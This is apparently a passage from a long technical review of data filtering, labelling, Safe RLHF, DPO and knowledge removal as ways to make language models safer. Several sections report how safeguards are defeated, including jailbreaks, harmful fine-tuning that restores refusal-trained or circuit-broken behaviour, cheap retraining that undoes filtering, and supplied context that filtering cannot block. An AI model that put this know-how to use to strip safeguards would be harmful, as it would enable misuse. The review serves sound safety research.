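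On code, the two capability measures give different results for filtering. The filtered model's predictions were the furthest from those of Codex, but only filtering matched plain likelihood when each model had 100 attempts at a programming problem. Korbak and colleagues note that the first measure favours models trained by plain imitation, because GPT-3 was trained that way. The case for labelling is therefore stronger on prose than on code.

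Unlikelihood's robustness on toxicity is also hard to interpret, because the model trained with it was so poor at predicting words. This may be partly because the objective counted a sentence as bad if its estimated probability of toxicity was above 0.078%, which probably penalized many harmless sentences.

No objective made the models safe against a persistent attacker. The average score of the responses was still rising after ten rounds in every case.

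### Deleting documents but labelling sentences

The comparison between filtering and labelling is flawed because filtering acted on whole documents and labelling on single segments. If one sentence in a 40-sentence document has a toxicity score of 0.9 and the rest score zero, the document's average is 0.0225. This is far above the filter's threshold, so the filter deletes 39 clean sentences along with the toxic one.

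The opposite mistake can happen with personal details. The filter's threshold for these was 0.000286 details per character. An email address in a 100-character sentence gives that sentence a score of 0.01. If the document's other 99 sentences contain none, the document's average is 0.0001, which is below the threshold, so the filter keeps the address as an example to imitate, whereas labelling marks only that sentence as bad.

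Part of labelling's advantage may therefore come from its precision. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked substantially better on segments than on whole documents, and deletion might also improve if it were applied to segments. The filtered models were also trained on less varied text, because they went through the remaining documents repeatedly.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested something close to a sentence-level filter. They left toxic sentences in the documents but gave them zero weight in the training loss, so the model saw them as context but was not trained to produce them. They continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. This model produced significantly less toxic text than one trained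 to imitate all of the added documents, and it predicted ordinary text equally well. They did not test labelling, so a direct comparison is still missing.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also reports that more precise filtering works better, though on a different task, removing medical knowledge. Training a model to refuse medical questions worked better after a filter removed individual tokens than after it removed whole documents.

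Wang and colleagues separately object to labelling because, if the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can supply the "bad" label and make the model produce bad text. Korbak and colleagues blocked that label during their tests, but a developer can do this only while controlling how the model runs.

### Later tests of labelling and filtering

Later experiments support the claim that labels need not reduce capability. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) added quality labels to training text for models of 7.5 and 12 billion parameters, 60 to 100 times the size of the 2023 models. Another language model graded the documents on a five-level scale. In a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, labelling the mathematics and code raised the average benchmark score from 43.1 to 48.7. The labels described quality instead of harm, so the result is not evidence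 about safety at that size.

Even a label as crude as a web address can reduce toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text during training, then prompted the model with Wikipedia's address. Measured with Korbak and colleagues' procedure, the output was significantly less toxic than that of a standard model. The Wikipedia prompt also reduced the standard model's toxicity, but by less.

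Filtering may reduce a model's capability more as computing power grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters and enough passes through the data made better predictions when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. They estimate that the same could happen for a 240-trillion-token web collection at about 10³⁰ training operations. Their filters removed foreign-language, repetitive and low-quality pages, which is far more than a safety filter would remove, so a safety filter would probably reduce capability less.

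The 2023 results also suggested that the judge's scores should shape training from the start. On personal details, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. After ten rounds of adversarial prompts, the model labelled from the start was as bad as a fine-tuned model was after one.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that timing matters for some kinds of safety but not others. They pretrained models of up to 3 billion parameters and inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents, including all those rated harmful. Each comment assesses the preceding text in the first person, according to a written set of values, so it both labels the text and gives an example of how the assistant should reason.

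Models trained on these comments resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) better than a plain model or one trained without the harmful documents. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining was enough for this, but only comments included from the start changed the models' choices in moral dilemmas that the training did not cover. Compared with late comments, early ones reduced risky choices by 19 percentage points in the larger model and by about 4 in the smaller one. When summaries replaced the comments, the smaller model followed the written values about as well as a plain model did, so part of the effect came from what the comments said.

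In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text, then added rewritten harmful documents and examples of refusals after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training. With ordinary sampling, the pretrained model was least safe when it had seen only safe text, and safest when the additions began at 20% or 60%. Adding them from the start worked best when the system also used harmfulness tags to steer its output. Filtering did not preserve capability better either, as models trained on safe text alone scored 36.1% on average, compared with 37.2% for models given the additions from the start. Because the additions included refusals, the poor safety result for filtering may reflect the absence of those examples as well as the absence of harmful text.

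Li and colleagues put the label after each segment, so the model learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it judges the text unsafe. Korbak and colleagues had put the label before each segment, where it acts as a request. In Li and colleagues' invented medical world, putting the label after the segment reduced the success rates of the two attacks from 30.6% and 43.2% to 7.6% and 2.2%. Accuracy on legitimate questions was 75%. The user doesn't need to supply a label, but the model may write an unsafe passage before judging it.

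### Penalizing harmful answers after pretraining

Developers can also leave much of the bad text in the pretraining data and penalize bad answers later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding text from the forum 4chan made pretrained models more toxic, but that once the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on the added text were less toxic than those trained without it. Other developers combine the two methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text, then training a separate safety model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final model learns from both this safety model and a more general one.

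Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), the method of Dai and colleagues, applies the Lagrangian method to a language model's answers. Its cost model C is trained with a two-part loss. The first part compares a more harmful answer with a less harmful one to the same question, using the formula that OSIL applies to pairs of segments. The second part uses crowdworkers' labels, which mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. This part is −log σ(C) for a harmful answer and −log σ(−C) for a safe one, where σ is again the sigmoid function, so it pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. For example, a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if the answer is harmful and 2.13 if it is safe. The comparisons teach the model to rank answers by harm, and the labels make zero the boundary between safe and harmful, which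 the multiplier needs. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, the current model answered a set of questions, crowdworkers judged the answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before updating the policy. From the second round on, they also searched for questions that still provoked harmful answers and added them to the set.

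The share of harmful answers on the evaluation questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final model as more helpful, and it gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. These results are based on judgments of the model's answers and do not measure whether it lost factual knowledge.

Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost with a fixed weight, using seven values between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. A better fixed weight might lie between the tested values, for example between 2 and 5, but finding it would take many training runs, whereas the multiplier is adjusted within a single run.

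Crowdworkers also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% of the time for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

The cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly as safe or harmful in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. The later answers may have been harder to judge because obvious failures had become rare. Training on the policy's own answers lets each new round correct some of these errors.

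### Successors to Safe RLHF

The negative costs make a limit on the average cost looser than it was for robots. If half of a model's answers have a cost of 1 and half have −1, the average is zero, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its answers are harmful. Very safe answers can also offset a few extremely harmful ones. Dai and colleagues included an adjustable margin that makes the limit stricter, but the limit still applies to the average.

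*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three successors that change this constraint. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the average limit with a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs, so safe answers cannot simply cancel out harmful ones. SafeDPO (2025) keeps the aim of Safe RLHF but replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

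*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, which can enforce a limit if it applies only to cost above that limit. Suppose the delivery robot loses 30 units of reward per unit of cost above 0.05. Raising its use of the fast lane from 25% to 35% would earn 0.4 more reward but incur a penalty of 0.6, so it stops at 25%. Any penalty rate above 20 gives the same result, and the policy does not swing between lanes. The rate still has to be high enough and the cost estimate accurate.

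Researchers still use the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues published. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses them to test a new algorithm on a language model with only 70 million parameters.

### Why lowering probabilities can damage a model

Safe RLHF penalizes whole answers through a cost model, whereas unlikelihood training penalizes individual tokens. The unlikelihood formula explains much of the damage. A network gives each possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, ordinary imitation pushes its raw score up with strength 1 − p, while the unlikelihood term pushes it down with strength p. The downward push is therefore 90 times stronger for a token with probability 0.9 than for one with probability 0.01.

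In an offensive sentence, the most predictable tokens are usually ordinary words such as "the" and "are". The penalty lowers the probability of these words most and barely lowers that of a rare insult. The probability it removes must shift to other tokens, but the penalty does not specify which ones.

Wang and colleagues observed this side effect. Their unlikelihood model had a perplexity of 17.91 on harmless Reddit text, compared with 17.14 for the model that gave toxic sentences zero weight. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The two models did equally well on the main pretraining data, so the damage was mostly confined to harmless text that resembled the penalized text. They also had to restrict the penalty to sentences rated at least 99% likely to be toxic, because penalizing doubtful cases made the model worse. Penalizing a good sentence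 by mistake trains the model away from good text, which does more harm than deleting the sentence.

### Preference pairs and DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, limits the downward push on bad text by comparing two answers to the same question. If y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, the loss is

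−log σ(β × log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β × log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)])

Each step raises the probability of y₊ and lowers that of y₋. The strength of the step is proportional to σ of the same difference with its sign reversed. At the start the two models are identical, so this factor is 0.5. If β is 0.1, both answers have 100 tokens, and training has made every token of y₊ 10% more likely and every token of y₋ 10% less likely, the factor falls to 0.12. The more clearly the model already separates the two answers, the less the pair affects it. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate.

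TraC, the trajectory classifier for robots, uses the same kind of score relative to a frozen clone. It classifies trajectories one at a time, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers. Each pair includes a specific answer that should become more likely, which unlikelihood training lacks.

The limit is incomplete, because the loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss still falls, and the lost probability moves to answers that nobody has judged. DPO also has no cost limit. Because it uses a single ranking, the people who compare the answers have to decide how much helpfulness a given risk is worth.

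Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the usual objective of RLHF, which maximizes a reward r minus β times a measure of the distance from π_ref. The best policy for that objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the original model refuses a harmful request half the time and complies half the time, β is 1, and refusing scores 3 points higher, the new model still complies 4.7% of the time. With β = 0.5, it complies 0.25% of the time. The term that protects the model from damage also preserves some of its bad behaviour.

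*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) interprets this formula as Bayesian inference, in which the original model gives the starting probabilities and human preferences are the evidence that updates them. Labelling text during pretraining follows the same rule, because asking the model for "good" text multiplies each text's original probability by the chance that the judge would call it good. Deleting bad trajectories also changed the robot's probabilities by this rule.

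In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than a standard form of RLHF, and its summaries and dialogue were as good or better. These tests did not target harmful answers.

### Fine-tuning on good answers alone

Supervised fine-tuning on approved answers is the counterpart of filtering at this stage. It raises the probability of each approved answer and lowers the rest only because probabilities add up to 1. The data doesn't mark a harmful answer as worse than a clumsy one. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 20% of the time and gives a harmful answer 40% of the time. If training raises refusals to 60% and everything else shrinks in proportion, the harmful answer still has a probability of 20%.

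Training only on good answers can still work well for requests like those in the training data. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models this way and varied the share of answers that dealt with safety from 0% to 60%. The first few percent sharply reduced successful jailbreaks, but raising the share above 5% helped little more. The extra safety examples hardly affected the models' choices in moral dilemmas.

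The refusals were also easy to undo. When Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry education, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. The researchers did not train any models on rejected answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether preference pairs would have made the refusals last longer.

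## Removing dangerous knowledge from a language model

Minder and colleagues' models began to answer harmful requests again after some extra training on chemistry lessons. The models' refusal training had made harmful answers less likely, but it had probably not erased the information that such answers need. A penalty on harmful answers changes a model's dispositions, such as refusing certain requests, but can leave its knowledge intact. Even if the penalty works, anyone who can reverse the change can recover that knowledge. Filtering the pretraining text aims to prevent the model from learning dangerous information at all.

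The difference between the two methods matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Users can retrain these models however they like, and the developers cannot monitor them or recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that further training could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps (updates of the parameters, each on one batch of text). They tested whether the effects of filtering last longer.

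### Filtering out text about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning a narrow part of biology that includes dual-use virology and the history and science of bioweapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover subjects close to dangerous work.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from papers on the target subjects. About 92% of web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents in chunks and deleted a document if any chunk scored above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred to delete too much rather than too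 little. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The "strong" filter deleted every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and deleted 4.96%. The filtered models made slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, so all models trained on the same number of tokens.

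Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a version of the test that hides the options from the model and checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability.

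| Training data | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | MMLU (general academic knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the weakly filtered model scored 9 points above. Some of those 9 points may come from clues in the options that the screening missed.

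Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain in general ability comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Without that test, the unfiltered model averages 59.0% and the weakly filtered one 59.2%. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that trains the model to produce scrambled internal activity on harmful text and its usual activity on harmless text. Like a penalty, circuit breaking keeps the unsafe examples and trains against them. Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better when the answer options were shown and filtering slightly better when they were hidden.

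### How long the ignorance lasts

The approaches differed much more when O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models on text about the target subjects. The filtered models still substantially resisted learning the material after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after training could withstand.

Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biothreat scores. Such text contains little about the target subjects, so the knowledge that returned must still have been in the circuit-broken model.

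Other studies found smaller margins. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model and measured how much biology text it needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. It needed 85 to 92 million tokens after filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford ran a similar test with medical knowledge and a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Recovery took only 1.5 times as many tokens after deleting medical documents as it did after RMU. The advantage of filtering therefore varies widely with the subject, the filter and the method it is compared with.

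O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that 10,000 steps would restore the knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported that the models were still resistant at that point. They also assume that the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be harder to obtain than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which cover only fairly harmless material.

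Filtering protects best when the removed information is hard to find elsewhere. If the information is public, someone can train the model on it and largely undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, leaving out all proteins from viruses. Training the models on the missing sequences afterwards restored almost all of the lost abilities and cost at most $80, even for the largest model.

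### Information in the prompt

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They lacked particular facts but could still read and reason about a passage that contained them.

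Circuit breaking did interfere with this ability, so the two methods complement each other. Models with both safeguards gave the best results across the range of attacks. They also resisted prompts containing worked examples, which had partly defeated filtering alone. But no combination withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied information.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, and this weakness matters more if the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model adds little danger, because its user could run the same search. This is less reassuring if the model understands the papers it finds better than the user does. The same property could be useful if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could connect it to a specialist database for trusted researchers and withhold the database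 from everyone else.

The researchers also tried adding false information about the target subjects to the training data, hoping this would be harder to undo than leaving the subjects out. It did not convincingly improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the subjects to use clues in the questions.

### Why facts are easier to remove than conduct

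These results seem to conflict with the finding that some exposure to toxic text can make a model easier to detoxify. O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a model trained without that part cannot learn it from the rest. Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests need no precise knowledge. A model can be abusive using words it learned from harmless text, and it can try to answer a dangerous question because it has learned to answer questions in general.

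They tested the second half of this hypothesis on 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, which had filtered out toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful retraining only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was more vulnerable to prompts with worked examples. Circuit breaking worked well on both. These are small models, and the two sets of experiments differ in more than the kind of text removed, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on a wider set of studies and concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, which is compatible with this hypothesis.

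If the hypothesis is right, filtering suits dangers that come from knowledge of rare facts, while dangers that come from a model's tendency to do something harmful call for penalizing that behaviour during training.

Some dangerous abilities are hard to filter out because they overlap with useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of offensive hacking, which is closely tied to the skills that defenders use, and raises the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has correctly approved. A model that understands programs well enough to repair a security flaw may also be able to exploit it, and no set of documents teaches only how to exploit flaws.

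### What classifier errors cost

Suppose a developer filters a million documents, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly removes 2% of the rest. It leaves 500 harmful documents in the data and deletes 19,800 harmless ones, so only 32% of the 29,300 deleted documents are harmful. Both error rates look low, but harmless documents are so much more common that 2% of them outnumber all the harmful ones.

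A second check can save many of the harmless documents, but it also leaves more harmful ones in the data. Suppose another classifier reviews everything the first one flagged, and clears 90% of the harmless documents and 5% of the harmful ones. Filtering then deletes 1,980 harmless documents instead of 19,800, but leaves 975 harmful documents in the data instead of 500. The choice between O'Brien and colleagues' strong and weak filters involves the same trade-off.

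On the broader test set, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. But more than a third of the documents in that set were target documents, a far higher share than on the web. If 1% of web documents were on target, a filter that deletes 8.42% of all web documents could be right about at most one deletion in eight. The general test scores suggest that the model didn't need most of what the filter removed by mistake, but these tests may miss losses in specialized areas.

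Filters are most likely to delete harmless documents by mistake when they cover subjects related to the dangerous ones, so the model's knowledge of those subjects declines first. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An overly aggressive filter mainly harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's lead over chance, with no significant loss on the harmless tests.

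Shilov and colleagues compared two filters on Wikipedia. One deleted only biology articles, and the other also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because these contain some biology. The broader filter removed more of the model's biological knowledge but disproportionately damaged its knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. Even the narrower filter made the model slightly worse at those subjects. The conflict between removing one subject and preserving related ones was severe in Li and colleagues' invented medical world.

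A classifier's test score is also a poor predictor of how well it will filter. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model given written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no errors. But when they used it to double-check the decisions of a smaller classifier, the combined filter slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. The smaller classifier, which had scored 0.94, worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether a filter works, and that is expensive.

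### Deleting words instead of documents

Like Korbak and colleagues' toxicity filter, these document filters delete harmless sentences along with harmful ones. Rathi and Radford's filter classifies each token separately, so it can remove a passing mention of salmonella from an article about indoor farming and keep the rest.

The experiments tested two ways of removing a token. In the first, the model still sees the token as context but is not trained to predict it. In the second, a blank marker also replaces the token, so the model never sees it. The second way removes more knowledge but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

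The researchers chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn enough of it to give measurable results. They wanted the models to retain knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They varied how much text each filter removed, using models with 521 million parameters. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

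The effect on medicine can be measured by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was less than a 7,000th of the original amount after token removal and about a 30th after document filtering. These ratios can make the loss of ability seem larger than it is, because the last small improvements in prediction take most of the computing power. But the token-filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Restoring their medical ability through further training took 13 times as many tokens as it did after RMU, compared with 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

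A token filter needs a classifier that can judge words in context, since "virus" may be a medical term or a computing one. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of text using a larger model's internal features, some of which respond to medical content. They then trained a small classifier on those labels to process the full dataset. A classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, which is useful for subjects where detailed labels are hard to get.

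Labelling errors mattered more. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, the first few extra mistakes weakened the filter most. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, and large models can still learn much of the harmless material from what remains. But this approach lowers performance overall and works only if the developer can afford a large enough model.

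Even with perfect labels, the filter would be inexact, because it removes text about medicine when the aim is to remove whatever text makes a model good at medicine. Some of that text may contain no medical terms.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, dealt with missed documents differently. They kept the unwanted text in the training data but directed what the model learned from it into a small set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology.

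Training treats three kinds of text differently:

- For text flagged as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
- For text that is confidently not biology, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For all other text, the whole network makes the prediction and every parameter can change.

The last group contains the biology that the classifier missed. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialize in biology, they contribute most to predicting biology text, so training changes them most, even when the text is unlabelled. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the size of the changes.

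They measured how much still leaks into the rest of the network by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and then removing its knowledge of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model still knew as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from 0.7% of that unlabelled text. In other settings, with up to 40% unlabelled, the figure stayed between 0.5% and 2%. With ordinary filtering it is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. At the same rates, the 500 missed documents in the earlier example would teach the model about as much as three to ten documents normally would. Dangerous biology is much harder to separate from ordinary biology than Spanish is from English, so real leakage would probably be higher.

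In the Wikipedia experiments, the method removed more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved knowledge of neighbouring subjects better than the broader filter. The removed knowledge was as hard to restore as it was after the broader filter. The method made training about 5% to 6% less efficient. The models had at most 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer dangerous questions.

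*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) developed the idea further with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When every document had a correct label, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. When half of the labels were missing, it worked considerably better, though both methods left the model knowing a good deal about the unwanted subjects. The filtered model predicted them as well as a normal model does after 85% of its training, and the model without the modules predicted them as well as a normal model does after 60%.

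Modules also let a developer offer different versions of one model. Four modules can be combined in 16 ways. A virology laboratory, for example, could use a version with only the virology module. Training a separate filtered model for each of five versions took five times as much computing power. If the developer publishes the weights, however, it has to delete the modules first, or anyone can switch them on.

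The separation is harder to achieve after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method called REX, which moves dangerous knowledge in a finished model into parts that developers can remove. When the researchers applied only the rule that Shilov and colleagues use and then removed those parts, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge. The rule keeps new knowledge out of the other parameters but does not remove knowledge already there. Even the full method left much of the knowledge in the model until a further clean-up step.

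### Evidence from larger models

All three studies that compared model sizes found that filtering was more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models predict specialist text mostly through their general command of language, which a filter does not affect, while larger models also learn the specialist content, which a filter removes from the training data.

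From the smallest protein model to the largest, the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it. For other proteins, the figure was 99%. A gap between filtered and unfiltered models that grows with scale was a drawback in Mohri and colleagues' tests of quality filters, but it is the goal when removing dangerous knowledge, provided that it stays within the unwanted subject.

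It is less clear whether larger models are harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The studies differed in design, because Rathi and Radford originally trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount. In the protein study, the absolute cost rose from less than a dollar for the smallest models to between $47 and $79 for the largest.

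The leading commercial models are far larger than any of these, and the trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a handful supplied in a prompt. If the filter's error rate stays the same, the number of missed documents also grows with the dataset. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models much more capable than the ones they trained, which a developer training the most capable model in the world could not do. *Open Technical Problems* also cites a 2025 study in which a filter was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and concludes that results may depend on the details of the filter.

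### What developers filter in practice

Developers disclose little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data in their 2025 documents, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much, how they did it or how they checked the result. The filters in the 2026 Beam report target sexual content and personal data, not weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues give figures for Anthropic, but only from an experiment on a "medium" model of unspecified size. They do not say which released models, if any, used the filter.

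Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA described in *Nature* in 2026, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Both models are open-weight. Species labels in their training data make the unwanted entries far easier to find than dangerous passages on the web.

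Whatever data the leading companies filter out, their most capable models still have dangerous knowledge. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. The safety of those models depends on how they are disposed to behave and on the safeguards around them.

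## Whether a model recognizes harm it never saw

A model that keeps its dangerous knowledge has to notice when a request, or its own reply, is harmful. A common argument against filtering is that it weakens this ability. The argument has three premises:

1. To avoid a harm, a model has to recognize it.
2. To recognize a harm, a model has to see examples of it.
3. Filtering removes the examples.

If all three premises are true, a filtered model cannot reliably avoid the harm its developers filtered out. But each may have exceptions. A delivery robot trained only on slow-lane trips has no accidents, even though nothing in its data marks the fast lane as dangerous. A language model might work out from news reports or safety warnings that something is harmful without reading an example of it. And later training can bring back the examples a filter took out.

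The first premise is more plausible for a language model than for the robot, because users choose the situations a language model faces. A user can type an insult or ask for a poison recipe, and a filtered model has to respond to text unlike anything in its pretraining data. Robots have a similar problem when small errors take them into states their safe data did not cover.

### What good examples alone can teach

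Theorists have studied the second premise since 1967, when E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can find out from good examples alone. In Gold's setting, a language is a set of sentences. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and knows that one of them is the true language. An adversary presents the sentences of the true language in any order, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence the learner names a candidate, without finding out whether it was right. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the true language.

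A small example shows why recognizing unseen harm is hard. Suppose all possible sentences are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are harmless or exactly one is harmful. The learner sees only harmless sentences, and an adversary chooses their order. The adversary holds back sentence 1 and presents the others in sequence. The learner must eventually label sentence 1 harmful, because otherwise it would fail if sentence 1 were the harmful one. The adversary then presents sentence 1, holds back the next sentence it has not yet shown, and repeats the process. Every sentence eventually appears, so all of them are harmless, but the learner has labelled harmless sentences as harmful infinitely many times.

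Gold proved that good examples are not always enough, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when they are. Every candidate language must have a "telltale", a finite set of its sentences that no smaller candidate within that language contains in full. In the example, the language of all sentences has no telltale, because however many harmless sentences the learner has seen, one of the rest could still be harmful.

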